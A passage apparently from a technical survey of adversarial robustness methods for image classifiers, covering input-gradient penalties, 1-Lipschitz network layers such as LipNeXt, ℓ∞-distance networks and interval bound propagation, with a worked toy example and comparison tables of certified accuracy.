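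Jakubovitz and Giryes derive a multi-class version, margin / (√2·‖J(x)‖F). It resembles the certified radius computed from the margin and the Lipschitz constant, but it uses the Jacobian's norm at one point instead of a bound on the slope everywhere. Their proof therefore gives a lower bound on the first-order estimate of the distance, not on the distance itself. They also found that, in an MNIST network trained with the penalty, the average Jacobian norm rose from 0.0315 at the original images to 0.055 at images altered by an attack.

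To turn the estimate into a proof, one has to allow for the error of the straight line. Finlay and Oberman write ω(ε) for the largest amount by which the difference between the best wrong score and the correct score can exceed its straight-line prediction within distance ε of any input. The prediction cannot change within ε if

margin − ω(ε) > ε·‖∇‖,

where ‖∇‖ is the gradient norm of that difference, in the norm matched to the attack. At B the margin is 1, the gradient is zero and ω(ε) = 2ε, so the formula certifies every radius below 0.5. This is the same radius that the Lipschitz constant gives. The infinite estimate came entirely from leaving out ω.

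ω is hard to compute exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling, and they describe the resulting bounds as heuristic. For one CIFAR-10 network, the estimated upper bound on the error rate at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 was 55.30%, but their attacks produced an error rate of 58.69%.

### Early results and stronger tests

Jakubovitz and Giryes applied the penalty after ordinary training, in a second phase. They reported better results than adversarial training and other gradient penalties against two attacks, FGSM and DeepFool, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. FGSM takes a single gradient step, and DeepFool repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. Both attacks are a weak test of this defence because they rely on the local slope that the penalty reduces.

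Accuracy against a one-step attack can badly overstate a network's robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step adversarial examples. Late in training, the network had 52% accuracy against FGSM, a one-step attack, but 9.78% against 100 steps of PGD. This failure, in which a network learns to resist only the attack used in training, is called catastrophic overfitting.

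In 2019, Finlay and Oberman wrote that the evidence for input-gradient penalties was mixed and that the method had not matched multi-step adversarial training. They tested their own version on 1,000 images with four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and recorded the smallest successful perturbation for each image. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, their best penalised network kept about 41% accuracy, compared with 54% for adversarial training at that radius. The penalised network had higher clean accuracy, at 91% against 84%. At radius 2/255, the best penalised network came within two percentage points of adversarial training.

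They called the penalty competitive, which is fair at a radius of 2/255 but generous at 8/255. On ImageNet, the penalty cut the top-five error rate (how often the true class was not among the model's five highest-ranked classes) under attack at 2/255 from about 90% to 53%. At 8/255 it was still 96%.

### The 2024 ImageNet study

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much stronger results with almost the same penalty. They minimised

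0.8·L + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇L‖₁,

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient at the unperturbed image, ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of the pixel values. Training used double backpropagation and no adversarial examples. The network was Swin-B, a vision transformer, which they started from published weights and trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set.

The main test was AutoAttack with ℓ∞ perturbations. The comparison network was adversarially trained with three PGD steps at radius 4/255, and it also started from published weights.

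| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty thus reached about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time. The small gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may understate the advantage of adversarial training, since a network adversarially trained at those radii might have done better. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

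A defence that shrinks gradients may only be masking them, so the study includes several checks. AutoAttack contains an attack that uses no gradients. Doubling the number of steps in the other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were less effective than those computed on the penalised network itself, leaving accuracy at 63.59% rather than 54%. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the radius grew. These checks show none of the usual signs of masking, though they do not prove robustness.

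The study includes a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255. The penalised network scored 39.60% under AutoAttack and 77.74% on clean images, while the adversarially trained one scored 42.05% and 69.81%. Under ordinary PGD, the penalised network had scored 46.66%, about seven percentage points more than under the stronger AutoAttack. The adversarially trained baseline was also weak, since the older CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, a different network, has higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy.

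Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried controlling the gradient's direction without penalising its size. In robust networks, gradients are largest along the edges of objects. Training the gradients of the class scores to line up with image edges gave 35.02% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, with 76.80% clean accuracy.

### Why smooth activations mattered

Earlier gradient penalties had mostly failed on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference between those results and their own to the activation function. They took a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with ReLUs, and replaced the ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, which resemble ReLU but bend gradually around zero. They briefly retrained each version, then gave it the same 50-epoch training with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training.

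| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GELU added 23 percentage points of robust accuracy with the penalty and one with adversarial training. The penalty gained more because training with it requires differentiating the network's slopes. In a ReLU network, the gradient of a score is constant within each region and jumps at the region's edge. In the example network, slightly shifting the threshold of one ReLU moves the edges but leaves the gradient of m at A at exactly (2, 0), so the derivative of a penalty on that gradient does not depend on how near the edges are. With a smooth activation, the slope changes gradually,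 and training can adjust the network before an input crosses an edge.

The comparison used one penalty strength, so it does not show that gradient penalties always fail with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman's networks used ReLUs and gained some robustness. Their finite step may have helped, since it can cross an edge and so include the effect of the new slope. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that the choice of optimiser and a low initial learning rate were essential, and suggested that these details may have contributed to earlier failures.

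### Penalising curvature

Measurements on the Swin-B networks help to explain the remaining gap to adversarial training. At clean images, the average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient was 0.31 in both the penalised and the adversarially trained network, and the average spectral norm of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, was nearly the same (0.79 and 0.75 respectively). Along the path from a clean image to an attacked one, however, the gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalised network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted to the clean images, where the penalty applied.

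An obvious response is to penalise the change in slope as well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a curvature penalty in 2018, and Qin and colleagues proposed training for local linearity in 2019. In 2023, Rocamora and colleagues offered a cheaper local-linearity penalty as a remedy for catastrophic overfitting. It draws two random perturbations η₁ and η₂ from the ℓ∞ box and a random α between 0 and 1, and averages the square of

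αL(x + η₁) + (1 − α)L(x + η₂) − L(x + αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂).

This expression is zero wherever the loss is linear. On the Swin-B networks, its average square was 3.55 × 10⁻³ after ordinary training, 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ with the gradient penalty and 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ with adversarial training.

A local-linearity penalty covers a neighbourhood instead of a single point, but it can still miss changes outside that neighbourhood. The example network is flat around B up to an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5, and the boundary is at distance 1. The penalty at B is therefore zero for a box of radius 0.5 or less.

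### Layer-wise penalties in 2026

Two papers from 2026 move the penalty inside the network. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, adds up the squared Frobenius norms of the Jacobians of the separate layers and divides by the number of layers. For a layer with weight rows Wᵢ, inputs zᵢ to its activations and activation function φ, the contribution is

Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)²·‖Wᵢ‖².

The program can compute this during the forward pass, without double backpropagation. In the example network, the hidden layer contributes 4 at A, where both ReLUs are active, and 0 at B, where neither is. The penalty therefore has the same blind spot at B as the others.

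Martnishn compared six training methods on eight datasets with four activation functions and five random seeds, for 960 runs. Average test accuracy was 76.70% with the layer-wise penalty, 76.55% with dropout (switching off random units during training), 76.43% with spectral normalisation (limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix) and 76.27% with none of these. The layer-wise penalty's advantage over using none of them was statistically significant, but its advantages over dropout and spectral normalisation were not.

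All the networks were small, with two or three hidden layers, and the penalty strength was fixed. The robustness tests used wrong training labels and random noise, not adversarial attacks. Martnishn accepts that further tests are needed before the findings can be extended to adversarial perturbations.

*Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (Martnishn and Anderson, 2026) combines a related penalty with trainable polynomial activation functions. Its MNIST experiments measured the size of input gradients across test images. In the largest ReLU network, the layer-wise penalty reduced the 99th percentile of gradient size from 3.63 to 1.68, while accuracy fell from 97.97% to 97.24%. Spectral normalisation reduced the percentile more, to 0.66, with 95.90% accuracy.

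They also state that limiting each layer's Jacobian norm bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network by the product of the limits. This is true only if the limits hold at every possible input, but training controls an average over the training data. At B, the product would be zero even though the network's Lipschitz constant is 2.

Both papers test a penalty on the input gradient of the loss and find that it makes little difference. Martnishn reports an average accuracy of 76.36% with the penalty, only 0.09 percentage points above training without any of the methods. In Martnishn and Anderson's largest ReLU network, however, the average input gradient was 0.108 with the penalty and 0.102 without it. The penalty did not reduce the gradient there, so it was probably too weak. These comparisons therefore provide little evidence against the ImageNet study or about input-gradient penalties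 at an effective strength.

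## Networks with a known Lipschitz constant: from Parseval networks to LipNeXt

Unlike a Jacobian penalty, which acts only at the training inputs, a limit on the weights holds at every input, so it can provide the Lipschitz constant needed for the margin certificate.

### The product rule

If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and the constant of ReLU is 1.

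In the example network, the hidden layer has weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a spectral norm of √2. The output weights (1, 1) also have norm √2. Their product is 2, which is the network's exact Lipschitz constant, so the certified radius is still 0.5 at both A and B.

In other networks the product can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and ½, and the next multiplies them by ½ and 2. Each layer has norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged. A stack of ten such pairs has a true constant of 1 and a product of about a million.

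The looseness arises because the direction one layer stretches most is not the direction the next layer stretches most. An orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation or reflection, preserves the length of every vector, so this mismatch cannot occur. The hidden weights of the example network are √2 times an orthogonal matrix.

Tighter bounds on an existing network take much more computation. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) describes a bound that treats all the layers together as one semidefinite program, whose solution time grows with the cube of the number of activations. Most work on image classifiers instead builds networks for which the simple product of the layers' constants is tight, usually with a constant of at most 1 in every layer. Such networks are called 1-Lipschitz.

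### A penalty towards orthogonal weights

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖F².

The penalty is zero exactly when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. Brau and colleagues point out that, with suitable constants, a gradient step on this penalty is also a step of a classical method for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each step replaces every singular value s (the factor by which W stretches one of a set of perpendicular directions) with s(3 − s²)/2. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

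During training, however, the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality again, and there is time for only a few penalty steps per update. The weights therefore end up only close to orthogonal, and the Lipschitz constant has no strict limit.

GloRo training, introduced by Leino and colleagues in 2021, does not require layer norms to reach a fixed target. In each forward pass, the program estimates every layer's norm, multiplies the norms together, and uses the product in the training loss. The certificate divides the classification margin by the finished network's product.

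### Weights that meet the limit for every parameter value

In a parameterisation, training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into the layer's weight matrix, which has norm at most 1. The table applies six such formulas to the θ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose singular values are 1.62 and 0.62. In the formulas, A stands for θ − θᵀ.

| Method | Formula | Resulting rows | Singular values |
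|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ/‖θ‖ | (0.62, 0.62), (0, 0.62) | 1, 0.38 |
| AOL | θD, with Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ\|θᵀθ\|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2) | (0.71, 0.58), (0, 0.58) | 1, 0.41 |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | (0, −1), (1, 0) | 1, 1 |
| Skew-orthogonal (SOC) | exp(A) | (0.54, 0.84), (−0.84, 0.54) | 1, 1 |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | (0.89, 0.45), (−0.45, 0.89) | 1, 1 |
| BRO, using only the first column v of θ | I − 2v(vᵀv)⁻¹vᵀ | (−1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 |

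Spectral normalisation and AOL ("almost orthogonal Lipschitz") keep the norm at 1 but may shrink vectors in other directions. The other four always give orthogonal matrices. BRO needs a θ with fewer columns than rows, because a square invertible θ always gives −I.

The Cayley map is easy to follow in two dimensions. Only the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ matters. Call it t. Then A has rows (0, t) and (−t, 0), and the formula gives

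1/(1 + t²) · [rows (1 − t², −2t) and (2t, 1 − t²)].

For t = ½, the rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are perpendicular and each have length 1. Every value of t gives a rotation, so an ordinary gradient step on θ cannot break the limit.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the map misses orthogonal matrices that reverse some direction (those with an eigenvalue of −1). The example network's hidden weights, divided by √2, are a reflection, so the map cannot produce them. Swapping the two hidden units leaves the network's output unchanged and turns the reflection into a 45° rotation, which the map produces when t ≈ 0.414.

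Spectral normalisation has a different weakness, because programs usually estimate the norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. For the θ in the table and a starting vector of (1, 0), the estimates are 1, 1.581 and 1.617, and the true norm is 1.618. The estimates approach the true norm from below, so stopping early leaves the layer's Lipschitz constant slightly above 1 and makes the certified radius too large.

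CPL and SLL layers include the activation in their formula. A CPL layer with one weight vector w of length 1 computes x − 2w·ReLU(w·x + b). This leaves inputs on one side of a plane unchanged and reflects those on the other side across it, which never increases the distance between two inputs. SLL uses the same idea, but with an AOL-style scaling in place of CPL's spectral norm.

### Why convolutions are harder

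Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position. Giving the kernel a norm of 1 does not guarantee that the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because neighbouring positions share inputs. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (0.6, 0.8) has norm 1, but it multiplies a constant signal by 1.4 and the size of an alternating signal by 0.2.

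The matrix of a convolution on an s × s image with c channels has s²c rows and columns, so orthogonalising it directly would take far too much computation. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits the convolution into one c × c matrix per frequency. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of these matrices has norm at most 1.

Cayley, LOT and BRO layers apply their formulas to each frequency separately. The equivalent kernel would be as large as the image, so even after training they multiply in frequency space and transform back. AOL and BCOP produce an ordinary small kernel instead. BCOP builds a k × k kernel from 2k − 1 orthogonal matrices. SOC replaces the matrix exponential with a series of repeated convolutions, which it has to compute for every new image.

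### ReLU, GroupSort and the absolute value

Dividing both sets of weights in the example network by √2, and its bias by 2, makes every layer 1-Lipschitz and turns the score into m/2, but the certificates do not change. At B the score is −0.5, although the boundary is 1.41 away. A 1-Lipschitz score can equal the true distance only if it changes at a rate of 1 all the way to the boundary. ReLU prevents this because it returns a constant wherever a unit is inactive.

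GroupSort avoids the loss by sorting the values within small groups of units. With groups of two, it is called MinMax or MaxMin. Near any input without ties, it applies a fixed reordering to the values, so the gradient keeps its length. The absolute value also preserves the gradient's length. ReLUs can represent it as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the norms of the weight matrices then multiply to 2, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

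Absolute values allow an exact version of the example. Let

- u = 0.924x1 + 0.383|x2|
- v = 0.383x1 − 0.924|x2| + 0.271
- g = 0.924u + 0.383|v| − 0.604.

The weights for u and v form an orthogonal matrix and the output weights have length 1, so the product of the constants is 1. Up to rounding, g has the same decision boundary as m. It equals 0.5 at A and −1.41 at B, so both certificates match the true ℓ2 distances. The poor certificate at B therefore came from how the first network represented the boundary.

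Brau and colleagues also say that ReLU can be used in residual layers, which add their input to their output. In one dimension, a CPL layer without a bias computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|.

### Training for margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can classify well and still have certified radii close to zero, because limiting the slope does not enlarge the margin. With several classes, certifying radius ε requires a margin M above √2·ε, which is about 0.20 at the usual radius of 36/255 and 1.41 at radius 1.

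The hinge loss, max(0, √2·ε − M), penalises any shortfall. A smoother alternative subtracts an offset a from the correct class's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, and applies cross-entropy. With two classes, and after multiplying by t, the loss is

t·ln(1 + exp((a − M)/t)).

As t approaches zero, this becomes the hinge loss with threshold a. The temperature t controls how much training continues to enlarge margins that are already sufficient. With a = 0.2, the loss gradient for a certified example with margin 0.7 is 17% as large as for an example with margin 0 when t = 0.25, and 69% as large when t = 1. A higher temperature therefore helps at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

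GloRo training adds an extra class, "abstain", whose score is the best competing score plus √2·ε times the network's Lipschitz bound. The network's prediction is certified at ε exactly when the predicted class scores higher than "abstain", so ordinary cross-entropy over the extended set of classes rewards certification. A later loss, EMMA, adapts the offset to the current closest competing class. The loss used for BRONet, a network built from BRO layers, gives less weight to examples whose margin already exceeds the target.

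### Bounds for one neighbourhood

A local Lipschitz constant can give a larger certificate when the steepest slope is far from the input, as it is from B. In 2021, Huang, Zhang and colleagues built local constants into training in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*. Their program bounds the input of every ReLU over the perturbation ball. If a unit stays inactive throughout the ball, the program deletes its row and column from the neighbouring weight matrices and computes the norms of the reduced matrices.

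At B, both ReLUs have an input of −1. A change of ℓ2 length r raises each input by at most √2·r, so both units stay inactive for every r below 0.71. The local Lipschitz constant is then zero, and the certified radius rises from 0.5 to 0.71. At A, both units are active, so neither can be deleted and the radius remains 0.5.

Huang and colleagues also gave each ReLU a learned upper limit, above which its output is constant, and trained the network to have more constant units. This removed over 45% of the rows and columns. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, certified accuracy was 54.3% with ReLU and 60.7% with a clipped MaxMin. However, the program must estimate new norms for every input. The largest later gains came from global Lipschitz constants in better-designed networks.

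### What the layers cost

Papers that introduce a new layer often use a larger network or longer training than earlier papers, which makes it hard to tell what the layer contributes. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues compared seven layers using the same architecture, loss and training time on one A100 GPU. They tested networks with about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters and tuned the training settings for each. The table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255 after 24 hours.

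| Layer | Certified | Clean | Time per training epoch | Extra work after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3% | 76.9% | about 3 times ordinary | repeated convolutions |
| CPL | 65.2% | 76.8% | slightly above ordinary | a second convolution |
| LOT | 64.6% | 76.6% | far above ordinary | Fourier transforms, more memory |
| SLL | 62.8% | 75.3% | near ordinary for small networks | a second convolution |
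| AOL | 61.5% | 73.7% | near ordinary for small networks | none |
| BCOP | 61.5% | 74.6% | far above ordinary | none |
| Cayley | 61.1% | 74.2% | far above ordinary | Fourier transforms, more memory |

Cayley and LOT are slow because preparing their weights takes computation that grows with s²c³. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB of memory. Under the time limit, the second-largest networks usually did better than the largest, which completed fewer passes through the data.

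Layers with a built-in residual connection (SOC, CPL and SLL) generally did best, but the ranking varied by dataset. LOT led on Tiny ImageNet with 21.9%, and CPL led on the larger photographs of Imagenette with 82.4%. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL for most purposes and SOC when computation is plentiful, and they suggest AOL or BCOP when predictions must be fast.

### LiResNet, BRONet and generated data

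Residual connections helped make deeper networks practical. Adding a layer's input to its output generally raises the bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant from L to 1 + L, so the bound for the whole network grows quickly with depth. LiResNet (2023) puts a single convolution with no activation inside each residual block, which makes the block one linear map, x + conv(x), whose norm can be estimated directly.

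Adding more than about a dozen blocks helped little, and the network still could not fit all of the CIFAR-10 training images. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) suggest that small amounts of looseness in each block multiply in a deep network and restrict it too much. They added eight large dense layers with orthogonal weights after the convolutions and trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model.

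Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 rose from the original LiResNet's 70.0% to 78.1%, and clean accuracy from 82.1% to 87.0%. The original had also used generated images, but from an older diffusion model. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 35.0% to 38.3%. The extra data depended on more than the benchmark, because Hu and colleagues discarded the worst fifth of the generated images using a classifier pre-trained on 940 million other images.

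Adding more generated data still helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

### How LipNeXt works

The remaining way to enforce the limit is to start with orthogonal matrices and change the training step so that they stay orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this approach to train 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. For an orthogonal weight matrix X and the ordinary gradient G, an update has three parts:

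1. Remove the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, which leaves G − X(XᵀG + GᵀX)/2.
2. Turn the result into a small matrix Δ with Δᵀ = −Δ, scaled by the learning rate and by running averages of past gradients.
3. Replace X with X·exp(Δ).

The exponential of such a Δ is orthogonal, and so is its product with X. In two dimensions, the update rotates X by a small angle.

Computing an exact matrix exponential at every step would take too long, but in large networks learning rates are low and Δ is small, so a few terms of the series are enough. The program uses I + Δ + Δ²/2 when the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05. It adds the next term when the norm is above 0.05 and another when it is above 0.25, and computes the full exponential only when the norm is 1 or more.

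The shortened series gives a matrix that is only approximately orthogonal. For a two-dimensional Δ at the 0.05 limit, each update stretches lengths by about 2 parts in 10 million, which adds up to 0.2% after 10,000 updates. The program therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. It also periodically goes back several steps and applies half of their combined update, which steadies training. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without the correction at the end of each epoch, and to 72.4% without the half-updates.

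This update works for square matrices but not for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. It also has no attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine distant parts of an input, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. To combine information from neighbouring positions, each block moves some channels by one pixel:

Z = σ(M·Rᵀ·S(R(X + p)) + b).

X now stands for the block's input, p is a learned code for each position, and R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. S shifts one sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions, wrapping around at the edges. The activation σ, which Hu and colleagues call β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. They use β = 0.75. Every operation in the block has Lipschitz constant 1.

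Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Their proof assumes, without showing it, that the two sides of an inequality are equal, and the theorem is false for very small images. For example, on a row of three pixels, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves distances. The theorem holds if the image is at least about twice as wide as the kernel, as it normally is.

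The shifts matter much more than the choice of activation. Removing them reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%, and shifting every channel gave 67.4%. Replacing β-Abs with MinMax gave 72.7%.

### Results at larger scale

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's advantage depends on the radius and the training data. In the table, "BRO" refers to a network with BRO layers in the comparison that used generated images.

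| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83M | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO | 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
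| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated data, the larger LipNeXt was better on clean images and at 36/255 but lost 2.6 percentage points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which the large margins a network learns on training images do not carry over to new ones. Generated data raised the same network's certified accuracy by 6.0 points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest. These gains are far larger than the difference between LipNeXt and BRONet at a similar size.

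Hu and colleagues name AOL as the only earlier method with a better result at 108/255 without generated data. AOL reached 49.0%, with a clean accuracy of 71.6%. Hu and colleagues' table also lists SLL at 47.1%, while their 2024 paper lists it at 51.3%.

Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks on ImageNet for radius 36/255 and radius 1, so each clean accuracy applies only to the network whose certified accuracy is beside it.

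| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, the two-billion-parameter network's certified accuracy is only 0.5 points higher than that of a BRONet trained with generated data, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. At radius 1, its certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher, but the only comparison is with a LiResNet about one fortieth of its size. Its clean accuracy of 57.0% is still about 20 points below that of the adversarially trained Swin-B transformer, which has no certificate.

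Hu and colleagues also varied the width and depth on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. With 32 layers, the results were:

| Width | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so each row has about twice as many as the one above. Certified accuracy rose by about 1.8 points with each doubling of the parameters and had not levelled off. Greater depth helped less, and at width 2,048 certified accuracy was 26.9% with 64 layers and 26.8% with 128.

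Training time stayed manageable, at 17.8 minutes per epoch for the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet, both expressed as time on one machine with eight H100 processors. LipNeXt can use a fast 16-bit number format, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers. Brau and colleagues caution that, with reduced precision, whether the Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout training and certification.

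### Why ℓ2 constraints suit ℓ∞ poorly

For images, the largest ℓ∞ box that fits inside an ℓ2 ball is small. On CIFAR-10, a certified ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees robustness only up to about 0.65/255 in ℓ∞, far below the usual 8/255.

Applying the product rule in ℓ∞ does not solve the problem. The ℓ∞ constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. This is 2 for each layer of the example network, so the product is 4, twice the true constant. The certified ℓ∞ radius therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at both A and B. Orthogonal weights don't help, because an orthogonal matrix with n rows can have an ℓ∞ constant as high as √n.

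ℓ∞-distance networks replace the weighted sum in each unit with a distance:

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

where w is a learned point and b a learned constant. If x moves by at most ε in ℓ∞, its distance to w changes by at most ε. Every layer of such units therefore has an ℓ∞ constant of 1, and so does any stack of them, with no constraint on the weights and no separate activation. The certified radius is half the margin.

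A single layer can separate A from B if one class's score is the negative of the ℓ∞ distance to A and the other's is the negative of the ℓ∞ distance to B. At A the scores are 0 and −2, so the margin is 2 and the certified radius is 1. This radius is exact because the two scores are equal at (0, 0).

Units that compute an ℓ∞ distance are hard to train because the distance depends only on the coordinate with the largest difference. Each unit's gradient is zero for all the other coordinates, so an update changes only one entry of w. An ℓp norm with a moderate p spreads the gradient over all the coordinates and approaches ℓ∞ as p grows. Training can therefore start with a small p that is gradually increased, as long as the final network uses the true ℓ∞ distance for its certificates.

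## Interval bound propagation: training against a proven worst case

Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds the network's outputs over the ℓ∞ box around each training input, and training adjusts the weights to improve those bounds. A Lipschitz limit, by contrast, applies across the whole input space, including regions with no data. With IBP, the network keeps its ordinary layers and ReLUs. Earlier attempts to train with interval bounds had been unstable, but Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found a loss and a schedule that made the method practical.

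### Passing a box through the network

IBP gives every unit an interval with a centre μ and a half-width r. At the input, μ is the image and r is ε for every coordinate. A linear layer with weights W and biases b produces intervals with

centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Each input can move the output by up to |w|·r in either direction, and the worst case adds up these movements. An increasing activation such as ReLU turns an interval from l to u into one from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). Repeating these steps layer by layer gives an interval for each class score, in about the time of two forward passes.

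At A = (1, 0) in the example network, the input to each ReLU lies between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε. For ε up to 0.5, m is therefore at least 2(1 − 2ε) − 1 = 1 − 4ε, which is positive when ε is below 0.25, so IBP certifies every radius below 0.25, compared with a true distance of 0.5. At B = (−1, 0), the ReLU inputs lie between −1 − 2ε and −1 + 2ε. Once ε exceeds 0.5, the upper bound on m is 2(2ε − 1) − 1 = 4ε − 3, so IBP certifies every radius below 0.75, compared with a true distance of 1.

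Both certificates fall short because IBP bounds the two hidden units separately. In the box of radius 0.25 around A, the first unit has its minimum, 0.5, at the corner (0.75, −0.25), and the second has its minimum, also 0.5, at (0.75, 0.25). IBP adds the two minima and gets m = 0, but at each of those corners the other unit equals 1, so m is 0.5. At B, the two units likewise reach their maxima at different corners.

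### A loss that cannot be too low

Gowal and colleagues compute the training loss from worst-case scores, taking the lower end of the interval for the correct class and the upper end for every other class. They apply the usual cross-entropy loss to these scores. Cross-entropy increases when the correct class's score falls or any other score rises. The intervals contain all the scores the network can produce for inputs in the box, so no input in the box can have a higher loss.

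For ε = 0.1 at A, the logistic loss is 0.31 on the clean input and 0.37 at the worst input in the box, and IBP gives an upper bound of 0.44. IBP training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss, while adversarial training minimises a lower bound, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

Gowal and colleagues also tighten the last step. Suppose the correct class scores 3h and another class 2h, where h lies between 1 and 2. Bounding each score separately allows a difference as low as 3 − 4 = −1, although the real difference is h, which is at least 1. Subtracting the scores algebraically before applying the interval rule avoids this error.

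### Getting the training to work

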